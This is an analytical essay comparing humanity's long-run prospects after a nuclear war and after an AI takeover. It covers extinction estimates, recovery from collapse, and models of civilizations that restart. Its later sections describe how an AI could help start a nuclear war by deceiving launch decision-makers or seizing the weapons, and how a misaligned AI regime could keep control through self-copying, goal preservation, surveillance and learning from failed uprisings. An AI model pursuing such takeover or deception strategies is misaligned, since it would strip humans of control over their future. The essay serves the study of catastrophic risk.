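Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on the 2007 nuclear winter simulations, guessed in an interview that the 150 Tg case had between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. He expected the survivors to live mainly by fishing and by farming with little or no fuel or fertilizer.

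The guess relies on a comparison with Toba, a volcano that erupted about 70,000 years ago. Our ancestors must have lived through many eruptions of that size over tens of millions of years, so each eruption probably had only a small chance of wiping them out. The comparison is imperfect because Toba is in the tropics and presumably spread its particles over both hemispheres, while the soot from a war would stay mostly in the north. Oman therefore concentrated on the Southern Hemisphere and gave a 1% to 5% chance that the climate there would be materially worse than after Toba. For the total risk to stay at or below 1 in 10,000, extinction would have to follow in no more than 0.2% to 1% of those worse cases, which is a confident judgement about conditions no human has experienced.

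Oman also acknowledged later research suggesting that Toba may have cooled the climate less than Oman's group had assumed. If a milder eruption still brought humanity close to extinction, as some evidence suggests, nuclear winter would be considerably more dangerous than the guess implies. The history of eruptions is also a biased sample, because nobody would be here to study it if one had killed our ancestors. Oman asked two colleagues for their opinions, and they replied "very close to 0" and "very low probability".

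### Six chances in a trillion

Vasco Grilo, a contractor for ALLFED writing in a personal capacity, estimated a much smaller risk of 5.93 in a trillion, or about 1 in 170 billion, that nuclear war causes human extinction in a randomly chosen year between 2025 and 2050. Unlike Oman's guess, this figure accounts for the chance that no war happens.

Grilo combined two estimates. One is what forecasters call an inside view, meaning that it follows the particular steps by which the event could happen. It multiplies three factors:

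- **1.31%**, the chance that someone explodes a nuclear weapon in war during the year. Grilo derived it from a 29% forecast for the period before 2050 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. It is close to the historical rate of one year with nuclear attacks in 79.
- **4.22%**, the chance that the world could then no longer produce enough food. Grilo simulated a million wars, taking the number of warheads and the share aimed at cities from Metaculus, and the soot per kiloton from a range based on the Los Alamos and Rutgers–Colorado results. In 4.22% of these wars the soot passed the threshold of about 84 Tg.
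- **One in a million**, the chance that such a shortage kills everyone. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which gives it roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying out in any year.

The product is about 5.5 in ten billion. The second factor is probably too high for the largest wars, because Grilo's simulation keeps soot per kiloton constant as a war grows, while it falls steeply in the Rutgers–Colorado cases. But the third factor affects the result far more and has much less evidence to support it.

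Grilo's other estimate is a prior, a starting probability based on past cases. From historical records of war deaths and 111 statistical models, Grilo calculated that a war of any kind has a 6.36-in-100-trillion chance per year of causing extinction. No recorded war has come close to doing so, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly the probability falls as wars get deadlier. One model that Grilo considered unreliable on its own gives 0.01% per year, more than a billion times as much.

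Grilo combined the two estimates by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. The result was 93 times smaller than the inside-view estimate. An ordinary average would only have halved that estimate.

One critic objected that the one-in-a-million factor is based on the ordinary lifespan of a mammal species, which averages over good times and bad, whereas the calculation needs the risk during a worldwide famine. Taken literally, the same reasoning would imply that nuclear war adds no danger, because humans are mammals and so would face a one-in-a-million risk per year in both peacetime and famine. Grilo answered that well-fed humans are much safer than a typical mammal and would become about as vulnerable as one only when food ran short.

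That reply deals with the paradox but gives no reason to think that a starving species faces only average danger. The factor is also a yearly rate, which Grilo applied once to a winter that could last a decade. Oman's guess for 150 Tg of soot is 10 to 100 times Grilo's factor, though Grilo saw no conflict because famines would begin with much less soot. Using Oman's upper figure of 1 in 10,000 for every such famine would raise the inside-view estimate to about 1 in 18 million per year.

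Another critic objected more broadly that nobody understands nuclear war well enough to justify a probability of 1 in 170 billion. A forecaster with that much confidence should expect only one mistake in 170 billion separate predictions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used models that made mass defaults on mortgage securities look extremely unlikely, but the defaults happened. When a model gives a tiny probability, most of the real risk comes from the chance that the model is wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is above 1 in 100,000, the overall probability is at least 1 in a million, even if the risk is otherwise practically zero.

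Grilo replied that complexity makes an estimate uncertain, but not necessarily higher. The human body is complicated, yet it is astronomically unlikely that anyone will grow to be 10 metres tall. Grilo also said that the one-in-a-million factor already allowed for unknown dangers. A panel of experienced forecasters put the risk before 2050 at about 1 in 280,000 per year. If they are right, Grilo's model misses 99.9998% of that risk.

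The critic did not find that surprising, and had the stronger argument. People know how tall humans grow because they have seen billions of them, but they have never seen a great-power nuclear war. If the main danger is something other than soot and lost calories, such as a pathogen that someone releases during the war, we should expect a calculation that follows soot and calories to miss nearly all the risk. Rejecting Grilo's figure does not make extinction likely, though, because the critic argued for a minimum not much lower than the forecasters' estimate, which is itself small.

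### An attacker trying to kill everyone

Governments at war would be trying to defeat each other, and few would have a reason to bomb Tasmania or Patagonia. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, considers a harder test of human survival. It examines whether an AI system trying to kill every human could succeed. The study's leader, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team set out to disprove the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI a conclusive extinction threat.

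According to Vermeer, even an AI system that launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if the AI system targeted the places with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. This last point is weaker evidence than the others, because less ash might still cause a very severe winter.

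The study looked at three ways AI could help start such a war: governments might give it a role in launch decisions, it might deceive the people who make them, or it might gain unauthorized control of the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by these routes. But the team could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens, and it considered powerful greenhouse gases a genuine extinction threat.

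The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, criticized the study in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. The group noted that the study dismisses extinction because a *single* nuclear winter probably would not cause it. An AI system that had taken control would not need to kill everyone in one attack, since it could pursue the survivors indefinitely. This is a good objection to using the study as reassurance about AI, but it does much less to weaken the finding about a war between states, because no one would be hunting the survivors afterward.

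Even so, states at war might use other weapons alongside nuclear ones. The RAND report warns that a pathogen would not have to be more than 99% lethal to cause extinction if an attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. A comment on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* adds that the Soviet Union worked on pandemic weapons for use in an all-out war, and that future states might also use drone swarms that could kill people in bunkers.

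Shulman, too, thinks most of the extinction risk comes from much larger future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons instead of thousands, along with biological weapons and armed robots. The premise that a nuclear war would leave survivors is therefore well supported for today's arsenals. It is much less secure for a war in the 2060s, or for one in which a government uses biological weapons as well as nuclear ones.

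### Whether intelligence could evolve again

If humans went extinct, another species might eventually evolve human-like abilities and build its own civilization. Grilo suggested this as a reason to worry less about extinction from an asteroid or a nuclear war than from AI, because an AI system that killed humanity could remain in control of the planet and prevent such a successor from emerging.

Humans appeared 66 million years after an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, so Grilo took 66 million years as the average time for a species like ours to evolve after a mass extinction. If the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, meaning that the chance of a successor evolving is the same every year, the probability that none evolves in the Earth's remaining billion habitable years is *e*^(−1,000/66), or about 1 in 4 million.

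Denkenberger objected that this assumes no more large asteroids or comets for a billion years. Grilo agreed and revised the calculation to assume that another extinction threat was as likely as the evolution of a successor in any given period. This doubled the average wait to 132 million years. The probability of failure rose to 0.0513%, nearly 2,000 times the original figure but only about 1 in 1,950.

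The 66-million-year figure comes from a single, biased case. Only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to measure how long it took, so we can't tell from the human example whether that time was typical or a rare piece of luck. Grilo set this issue aside. If the average wait were a billion years instead of 132 million, the chance that no successor would evolve in time would be 37%, and if it were 10 billion years, about 90%. Grilo also assumed that the successors' values would be about as good as ours, which matters if the aim is to replace what humanity would have achieved.

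## Whether civilization would recover from collapse

If people survive a great-power nuclear war, the long-run damage depends on what their descendants rebuild. In *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a collection of interviews by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Ord says that some people put the chance of recovery at 99.9% and others at 10%. Industrial civilization has never collapsed worldwide, and the only industrial revolution on record began in 18th-century Britain. Every estimate therefore relies on much smaller collapses and on guesses about what survivors could make.

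### Population, industry and a good future

Recovery can mean that the population grows back, that industry returns, or that humanity's prospects become about as good as they were before the war.

Population is the easiest of these to regain. Rodriguez calculates in the same interviews that after a loss of 90%, the world's population could recover in about a century at 2.2% growth per year, the fastest rate ever reached. At a rate more typical of farming societies, it would take about 240 years. Even after a loss of 99.999%, it could recover in about 1,200 years at 1% per year.

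Industry is harder to rebuild, because it needs fuel, metals and extensive knowledge as well as people. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that recovery need not recreate today's institutions or technologies. For example, a civilization that ran on dams and charcoal could still count as industrial.

A good future might not follow even if population and industry both recovered. Suppose 800 million people survive a war, and 300 years later their descendants number eight billion and have rebuilt the factories and laboratories. Humanity would have recovered by both measures, but it could still go on to build misaligned AI systems that take control of the world.

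### Earlier collapses

History has many examples of collapse, but none on the scale that a great-power nuclear war could cause. Ord notes that much of the literature concerns single states or dynasties, and that historians may count ancient Egypt as several civilizations that fell one after another. When Rome fell, the western empire broke up politically, but many of its people and cities carried on, the eastern empire survived, and China and the Americas were unaffected. The Black Death killed about a third of Europeans without causing even a regional collapse of civilization. These cases show that societies can survive terrible losses, but they are weaker evidence about recovery from a war that kills most people on several continents at once and leaves no healthy neighbours to trade with or learn from.

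Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, argued in the 2025 book Goliath's Curse that ordinary people often did well when ancient states fell, because they could go back to farming or foraging without rulers to tax them. Kemp expects a modern collapse to be far worse because most people now have specialized jobs and depend on global infrastructure for food and water.

The origins of civilization are more encouraging. People in several separate regions began farming within about 5,000 years of each other, after the climate warmed and stabilized around 11,700 years ago. Ord says civilization arose independently more than five times, and he finds it hard to believe that it would have only a 10% chance of returning.

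Industry is less reassuring because it arose only once. In a draft study of whether a collapse would cause lasting stagnation, Rodriguez describes three views among historians. Some think growing markets were enough, so Rome or Song China might have industrialized with better luck. Song China had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machines and printing with movable type, but its growth stalled when the dynasty fell in the 13th century. Others think industry also needed abundant natural resources, such as those an empire can extract from its colonies. A third group adds the need for a culture and institutions that reward invention, and perhaps for an unusual combination of cheap coal and high wages.

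We can't tell from a single industrial revolution whether such revolutions are likely or rare. By the 18th century, ideas and goods travelled so widely that other countries copied Britain before they had time to industrialize independently, so we would expect to see only one in either case.

### Lost skills and surviving books

Rodriguez starts from a pessimistic case in which the survivors' descendants lose industry and farming and go back to hunting and gathering. People have lost important skills before. Islanders in what is now Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stuck on their island for generations. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete until 1824, although they could still study the concrete Pantheon in Rome.

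Small populations are especially likely to lose skills. Most learners end up a little worse than their teachers, so a society keeps its skills only if a few learners turn out better, which is less likely in a small population. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) also warns that small groups would struggle to maintain the equipment, electricity and supply chains needed for any of the more advanced ways of making food.

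Unlike the islanders, survivors would have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 900,000 of them are in countries without nuclear weapons. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. In a dry climate, books can last for centuries. Survivors could use them to learn germ theory, crop rotation and basic chemistry, which took humanity thousands of years to work out. Books would be less useful for learning surgery or toolmaking, where much of the skill comes from practice.

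Survivors could also copy or repair what they found. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators. In the 1980s, a machinist made an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years to develop, but a survivor could take one from an abandoned workshop and use it to cut more.

A more persistent problem is that few people may be free to do this work. If almost everyone has to farm, few can become engineers, and hungry farmers are reluctant to risk a harvest by trying a new method. Rodriguez thinks survivors could eventually reach the productivity of 18th-century British farms, where one worker could support five other people. They would need good seed, decent tools and some way of making fertilizer. The harvest losses Jehn reports for a world without fertilizer and pesticides suggest how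 hard the early decades might be.

### Coal, oil and metals

The first industrial revolution ran on coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of it. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization and supervised Rodriguez's draft, expects oil, but not coal, to be hard for survivors to find, because drillers have already taken most of the accessible oil. Plenty of coal remains, some of it close enough to the surface to dig from open pits. One open-pit mine, North Antelope Rochelle in the United States, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Britain produced in 1850.

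That reply is weaker for a collapse in 100 or 200 years, when the surface coal might be gone, or for survivors who live far from a mine. In a 2015 essay, Dartnell concluded that industry without coal would be very difficult at best. Electricity is not the main obstacle, because survivors who understood magnets and copper wire could attach a generator to a medieval-style windmill. Researchers who did this got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours per year, compared with about 90,000 for the average American's way of life.

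Heat is harder to supply without fossil fuels. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can drive some industrial processes, but they can't easily reach blast-furnace temperatures. *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* explains that modern industry has few good ways to get such heat except by burning something. The fuel could be charcoal, which Brazilian steelmakers already use on a large scale.

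Far fewer people would need feeding, so forests would grow back over abandoned farmland within a decade or two and supply plenty of wood. But wood would become scarcer as the population grew. By Elizabethan times the English had cut down the forests near their towns, and they turned to coal as wood became more expensive. A charcoal economy is therefore easiest to run with a small population, even though industry benefits from a large one.

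In another excerpt from his essay, quoted in *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), Dartnell asks whether engineers could have built internal combustion engines without first learning from simpler steam engines. Survivors could take apart wrecked engines, which should make the steam stage less necessary.

Metals would probably be less of a problem than fuel, because the ruins of cities would contain huge amounts of scrap. Some chemicals would be harder to get than they were the first time. Miners have used up most of the easily accessible volcanic sulfur, so survivors would have to extract sulfur from pyrite. They could get phosphorus from crushed bones at first, but large-scale farming would eventually need mineral deposits.

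The philosopher William MacAskill thinks one reason to give up fossil fuels quickly is to leave some coal for anyone who has to rebuild after a collapse. In the end notes to his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the probability of recovery at 95% or more with today's resources, and below 90% if the easily accessible fossil fuels were gone, though he warned that both figures are extraordinarily uncertain.

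Resources matter more if civilization collapses repeatedly. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulates ten possible futures over 1,000 years. In the model, a civilization uses up a stock of resources at a steady rate. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, then lies dormant for some decades and starts again with part of the original stock. In one scenario, a competitive and fragmented society starts with 700 units and uses 1.5 per year, so its stock lasts about 467 years unless a disaster strikes first. After a collapse, it lies dormant for 70 years and regains only 70 units, enough for about 47 more years.

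Across the scenarios, the rate of resource use and the fraction regained after a collapse most influenced how much of the time civilization was active. But Blanco and colleagues say they did not base their recovery values on observation. The model also restarts civilization after every collapse, so it can't test whether recovery might fail altogether.

### A damaged climate

Soot from a nuclear war would clear within years or decades, but the carbon dioxide people have already emitted will keep the planet warmer for far longer. This is the main reason Rodriguez has become more pessimistic since writing the draft. If warming were extreme, farming could become much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to current levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

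MacAskill is less worried about warming as a cause of collapse. In a passage quoted in *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that farmers in temperate regions would suffer much less than those in the tropics, and that frozen land would open up further north. In the 80,000 Hours interviews, the environmental writer Mark Lynas gives much higher odds of collapse, about 60% at 4°C of warming and 97% at 6°C. But he expects people could still grow crops in places such as Alaska and the Arctic, even at 6°C.

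Lynas's reply is a stronger argument that humanity would survive than that it would rebuild industry. A few million farmers around the Arctic Ocean could keep the species going, but they might be too few, and too far from the old cities and mines, to restart industry for a very long time.

### Rodriguez's probabilities

Rodriguez estimated the chance of regaining industry by comparing two waiting times. Survivors try to rebuild, and meanwhile each year brings a small chance that a natural disaster kills everyone. If both waiting times follow exponential distributions, then

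probability that industry returns first = *E* / (*E* + *R*),

where *E* is the average wait for natural extinction and *R* is the average wait for industry to return. This formula reproduces Rodriguez's results. For example, if *E* is 14,000 years and *R* is 10,000, the probability is 14,000 / 24,000, or 58%.

| Time for industry to return | If *E* is 14,000 years | If *E* is 870,000 years |
|---|---|---|
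| About 300,000 years, as long as all of human history | 4.5% | 74% |
| About 10,000 years, if farming returns quickly but industry takes as long as before | 58% | 99% |
| 100 to 3,700 years, if books and ruins speed things up | 81–99% | 99.6–99.99% |
| 1,000 to 33,000 years, with the same help, if Britain's industrial revolution was a lucky accident | 32–93% | 97–99.9% |

The summary of Rodriguez's draft gives only one range for the chance of recovery, 97% to 99.99%. That range comes from the two most favourable cells in the draft's table for a recovery helped by books and ruins. The full table runs from 4.5% to almost 100%.

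The low figures are probably too pessimistic because they are based on a natural extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 that the true risk almost certainly does not exceed that rate, and they thought it was probably below 1 in 87,000. At 1 in 87,000, the formula gives a 90% chance of recovery if industry takes 10,000 years to return, and 74% if it takes 30,000.

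The high figures depend on a generous guess about how much faster the second attempt would be. Rodriguez multiplied together five effects on the speed of recovery:

- natural resources and leftover equipment, 0.5 to 1.5 times;
- surviving knowledge, 1.1 to 2 times;
- faster population growth, 1.1 to 3 times;
- inherited institutions and values, 5 to 10 times;
- any lasting distrust of technology, 0.9 to 1 times.

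The product is roughly 3 to 90 times the original speed. Most of the gain at the low end comes from institutions and values, the effect Rodriguez called very speculative. Without that effect, the second attempt could proceed at about half to nine times the original speed.

Rodriguez wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, with a label calling it outdated and a warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. Its figures have spread without the label. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports that Rodriguez found about a 90% to 97% chance of recovery after a nuclear disaster that killed 90% to 99.99% of people. It warns that very little research exists and that the conclusion could be mistaken, but not that the draft is outdated.

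Even if Rodriguez's estimates are right, they cover only the return of industry. They account for natural disasters but not further wars, and they stop before the rebuilt civilization has to deal with its own dangerous technologies.

### A model of repeated collapse and restart

A series of posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people in the effective altruism movement, tries to follow humanity beyond that point. The calculators in *two tools for rethinking existential risk* put the idea into practice. They use these states:

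- Extinction.
- Survival, the struggle to stay alive in the first years or decades after a disaster.
- Preindustrial, with technology from before the industrial revolution.
- Industrial, with factories but no weapons that could bring down civilization.
- Time of perils, with such weapons but without self-sufficient settlements on other planets. This is humanity's present state.
- Multiplanetary, with at least two self-sufficient settlements.
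- Interstellar, with settlements around more than one star, which the model treats as permanently safe.

From each state, civilization has some probability of moving to others. A preindustrial society either industrializes or dies out. A society in the time of perils might go extinct, fall back to an industrial or preindustrial state, or settle another planet. The model can therefore include a civilization that collapses and restarts many times before it becomes interstellar or dies out. *V* is the chance that a civilization in a given state eventually becomes interstellar. It is 0 for extinction and 1 for an interstellar civilization. For any other state, it is the average of *V* over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

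A rebuilt civilization must go through the time of perils again because the knowledge that helps people rebuild also helps them make weapons. For example, people can use the physics of nuclear fission to build both reactors and bombs. One suggestion was to leave survivors plans for spacecraft but not for weapons. The model's creator doubted this would work because today's rockets can't carry enough to settle another planet, and a society would probably develop dangerous biotechnology while improving them. Robert Zubrin, a leading advocate of Mars settlement, thinks a permanent base there would be almost impossible without nuclear technology.

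In more advanced versions of the model, each restart is harder than the last. For example, the first rebuilt civilization might burn the remaining accessible coal and leave none for the next. At current rates of use, known phosphorus might last between 260 and 1,390 years, enough for perhaps 2 to 14 civilizations if each used it heavily for a century or two.

The calculators produce very different results depending on the guesses that people enter:

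| Inputs | Chance of success from today | After a fall to an industrial state | After a fall to a preindustrial state | Cost of the preindustrial fall, compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calculator, early example | 52% | 27% | 23% | 56% |
| Full calculator, pessimistic | 38% | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| Full calculator, David Denkenberger's inputs | 62% | 57% | 45% | 27% |
| Full calculator, optimistic | 70% | 69% | 59% | 17% |

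In the early example, most of the damage remains even after people fully rebuild. A civilization that has returned to the time of perils has a 28% chance of success, compared with 52% today. A preindustrial society has a 23% chance, only five percentage points lower than the rebuilt civilization. With Denkenberger's inputs, by contrast, most of the loss comes from the risk that a preindustrial society never regains industry. A society that does regain it has almost as good a chance as ours.

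The calculators' creator calls the inputs guesses and says not to take the example too seriously. The calculators are mainly useful for showing people what their own assumptions imply. The final states are also open to dispute. Zach Weinersmith, who has written a book about space settlement, tells 80,000 Hours that a Mars colony might need a million people or more to survive the loss of Earth, and that putting many heavy, fast objects into space would itself be dangerous. If Weinersmith is right, becoming multiplanetary would take longer and provide less safety than the model assumes.

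### A chain of probabilities

A shorter calculation makes it easier to see which step matters most. Consider a war that causes a global collapse, and give each later step an illustrative probability:

| Step, given that the earlier ones succeed | Probability | Overall chance if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Some people survive and rebuild a lasting population | 99% | 45% |
| Their descendants regain industry | 90% | 50% |
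| They get safely through the period of nuclear weapons and advanced AI | 50% | 89% |

The overall chance is 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.50, or about 45%. With these numbers, the last step, getting through the dangerous period, is by far the least likely to succeed. Making it certain would double the overall chance, while making survival certain would hardly change it.

But it would be a mistake to blame the war for that whole danger, because humanity has to face nuclear weapons and advanced AI even if the war never happens. The future that is open today is uncertain too, so a recovered civilization needs prospects about as good as ours, not a guarantee. The fraction of the future's expected value that the collapse destroys is

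1 − (chance of survival × chance of regaining industry × chance of safe passage later) / chance of safe passage today.

This assumes that a secure future would be equally valuable in either case. If the chance of safe passage is 50% both today and after a recovery, the two chances cancel, and the collapse destroys about 11% of expected long-run value. If the chance falls to 40% after a recovery, the loss is 29%, and at 25% it is 55%. If the chance rises slightly, to 56%, the collapse would not reduce expected long-run value, even though billions of people would die.

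The second premise is therefore plausible, but it depends heavily on a comparison that few people have studied. Optimism about books and coal supports the 90% figure for regaining industry, but gives little reason to think that a second civilization would handle its most dangerous technologies as well as ours might.

### Facing advanced AI a second time

Survivors might try to avoid the danger by refusing to rebuild advanced technology. Rodriguez doubts that this would last. Every group would have to keep refusing for centuries, even though any group that rebuilt it would become richer and stronger. Enforcing a ban would probably require the kind of weapons and surveillance that the ban was meant to prevent.

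A nuclear arsenal poses a danger every year it exists, but *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* suggests that AGI would quickly lead to extinction, lasting safety, or a world that continues much as before with a powerful new tool. Humanity might therefore have to get through the greatest danger from AI only once, a difference from nuclear weapons that the restart model does not yet represent. A war before AGI would postpone that danger, leaving the survivors' descendants to face it instead of us.

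A civilization that recovered from collapse might handle AI better than ours. The memory of the catastrophe could make people more cautious, and a shortage of energy and advanced chips could slow AI development, giving researchers more time to make it safe. They might also have today's research on how AI systems go wrong.

Survivors would also inherit instructions for building AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the control problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, limit and stop them. Old papers and salvaged software could help survivors both build AI and control it, but copying a working design may be easier than rebuilding the laboratories, regulators and international agreements needed for control. Denkenberger has suggested that the trauma of a catastrophe might leave people less willing to trust strangers, which would make those agreements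 harder to reach. Denkenberger's earlier estimates of the harm from nuclear war focused on whether civilization would recover, but later ones also included the possibility that a war would lead to AGI with worse values.

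## Why an AI takeover is expected to be permanent

People rebuilding after a nuclear war would struggle with hunger, cold and lost knowledge, but no one would be trying to stop them. People living under an AI takeover would face an opponent that could act to stay in control. The third premise, that humans would not undo a takeover, depends on how long such an opponent could last. All human regimes eventually fall or change, but many of the causes might not apply to AI systems.

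*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most detailed case that it would be technically feasible for institutions run by AGI to pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The paper says little about how likely this is.

### What usually ends a regime

The historical examples here come from their paper.

| What ends or changes regimes | Example | Why it might fail against AI |
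|---|---|---|
| Invasion | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | No rival power would be left to invade |
| The example of other countries | Soviet party members lost faith after seeing that people elsewhere were richer and happier | There would be no free country to compare with |
| Death and succession | Later leaders changed course in the Soviet Union and China | Software does not age, and new copies can replace lost ones |
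| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | The AI systems would have too large a lead for an invention to help their opponents |
| Revolt | Soldiers or police join a coup, or stand aside | AI systems would do the work of soldiers and police |

It is unclear how much the deaths of dictators matter. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. Both could be right. Most dictators lose power before old age kills them, and one who did not age could still be overthrown by generals or a popular uprising. But when a regime outlives its founder, the next leader often has different ideas.

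AI could also remove a ruler's worry that subordinates will disobey. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have copied his own mind and filled every post in the Politburo, army and police with a copy. No soldier or police officer would then have had a reason to disobey him. A misaligned AI system would not need to invent a way to copy itself, because people already copy software routinely.

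### Copying goals without errors

To last, a regime first needs a reliable record of its values. Written laws are a poor record because they can't cover cases their writers never imagined, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AGI-based institution could instead store entire minds and run a copy of the original mind to consult whenever a new question came up.

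The stored data would also have to survive. Computers protect data by keeping extra copies and using the value that most copies share. Suppose each copy of a single bit, a 0 or a 1, has an independent 1% chance of flipping before the next check. The chance that most copies are wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 82 million with nine. Modern error-correcting codes provide similar protection with much less extra storage.

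Long calculations need protection too, because a small error early on can spoil everything after it. A calculation of *w* steps can be made reliable by using a number of steps proportional to *w* × log(*w*). Going from a billion steps to a billion billion therefore only doubles the extra work per step.

As with separate groups of human survivors, this arithmetic works only if the failures are independent. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would need to spread its copies around the world and replace any it lost. But spreading them out would not protect it from a flaw in the software, because every copy would share that flaw.

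### Keeping the systems loyal

An AI system can store its original goals perfectly and still stop pursuing them. It has to keep learning about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning might change them. Its goals also depend on concepts, and those can shift as it learns more. Finnveden and colleagues consider this the least certain part of their argument. They suggest several precautions:

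- Keep an original version of the system that has had no later experiences that could change its goals.
- For an important decision, start many copies of the original, describe the situation to each one differently, and let them compare their judgements.
- Reset working systems often to a state that other systems have tested thoroughly.
- Have systems that learn a lot on the job work under supervisors that learn much less.
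- Block any argument or piece of information that repeatedly makes later versions disagree with the original.

MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution meant, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

An institution that feared change enough could go further and halt philosophy, or even technological progress, so that it never had to apply its original goals to anything new. If it stopped before learning to live in space, it would eventually die with the Earth, but it could last many millions of years first. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability on that timescale because lasting that long is compatible with complete stagnation.

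### Disasters and rivals

A nuclear winter, a large asteroid impact or a large volcanic eruption would threaten people mainly by blocking sunlight and killing crops. AI systems don't need food, and with nuclear power or a few years of stored energy, they could keep running in the dark. Pandemics would not infect them either. Ord put the total existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and a prepared AI civilization should face less.

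People are a more plausible threat. Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, and tries to keep its power as long as possible. It would not depend on anyone who opposed it, so people could not bring it down by refusing to work. They would have to attack it, and it could watch them closely enough to stop them.

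In 2022, watching everyone around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. This assumes that each of eight billion people is assigned a system with roughly the processing power of a human brain, using computer chips rented for about $10 an hour. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. The annual cost would fall to about $19 trillion after two decades at the slow end of that range, or to just over $2 trillion after one decade at the fast end.

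Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or escaping into space and building one there. In this part of the argument, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about computer security. If one institution ran everything, a single hack might cause worldwide damage that a more divided world would avoid.

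"AGI and Lock-In" lists three things that could end even a well-run institution: a powerful alien civilization, running out of usable energy, and a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. None of these would help humans soon. First contact with aliens is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to alien life.

### A gap between the paper and a takeover

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues explicitly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, so the paper does not prove that misaligned AI would rule forever. Their argument assumes that someone has learned how to give AI systems the intended goals, whereas a takeover would probably happen because nobody had. The systems that took over might then have the same problem we have now, since any more capable successor they built might turn against them.

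Misaligned AIs that had taken over would be in a better position than we are to solve the problem of passing their goals on to successors. With no competitors, they could spend centuries on the research, or avoid building successors and keep running copies of themselves. Still, it is reasonable to be less confident that a misaligned system could preserve its exact goals than that a careful human government with well-understood AI could preserve its own.

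A takeover could be permanent even if the AI systems' original goals did not last, because the exact goals matter less to humanity than who is in control. If a system's goal gradually changed from filling the Earth with computers to filling it with telescopes, humans would be no closer to regaining control. That would happen only if the systems' goals changed in a way that led them to give control back, or if the whole AI civilization failed while enough people were still alive.

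### After a war and after a takeover

In the first days, people might be much better off after an AI takeover than after a nuclear war, because their cities could still be standing and most of them could be alive. But a war eventually stops because the governments fighting it make peace, run out of weapons or collapse. After a successful takeover, the AI systems remain in control of the weapons, communications and power supply.

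In the ten years after a nuclear war, soot would fall out of the stratosphere and farming would become easier, so the survivors' situation would mostly improve. AI systems could spend the ten years after a takeover building factories, copying themselves and looking for weaknesses in their own defences.

Nuclear war and AI takeover differ most when an attempt at recovery fails. If people in Argentina tried and failed to restart a steelworks after a nuclear war, people in Australia could try a different method, and nothing would adapt to stop them. A failed uprising against AI systems would show those systems which weakness to fix.

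It may still seem incredible that any regime could last a million years. If the chance of overthrow per century were constant, it would have to be below about 1 in 14,400 for the regime to have even odds of lasting that long, and no human government has been nearly that secure.

But the chance need not stay the same. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could start with enough stability to last for a few decades and use that time to become more secure. Suppose that the chance of overthrow is 10% in the first century and halves in every century after that. The chance that the regime is never overthrown is then

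(1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × …,

which comes to about 81%. In this example, half of the total danger to the regime falls in its first century. If humans are going to undo a takeover, they will probably have to do it early.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on having one try

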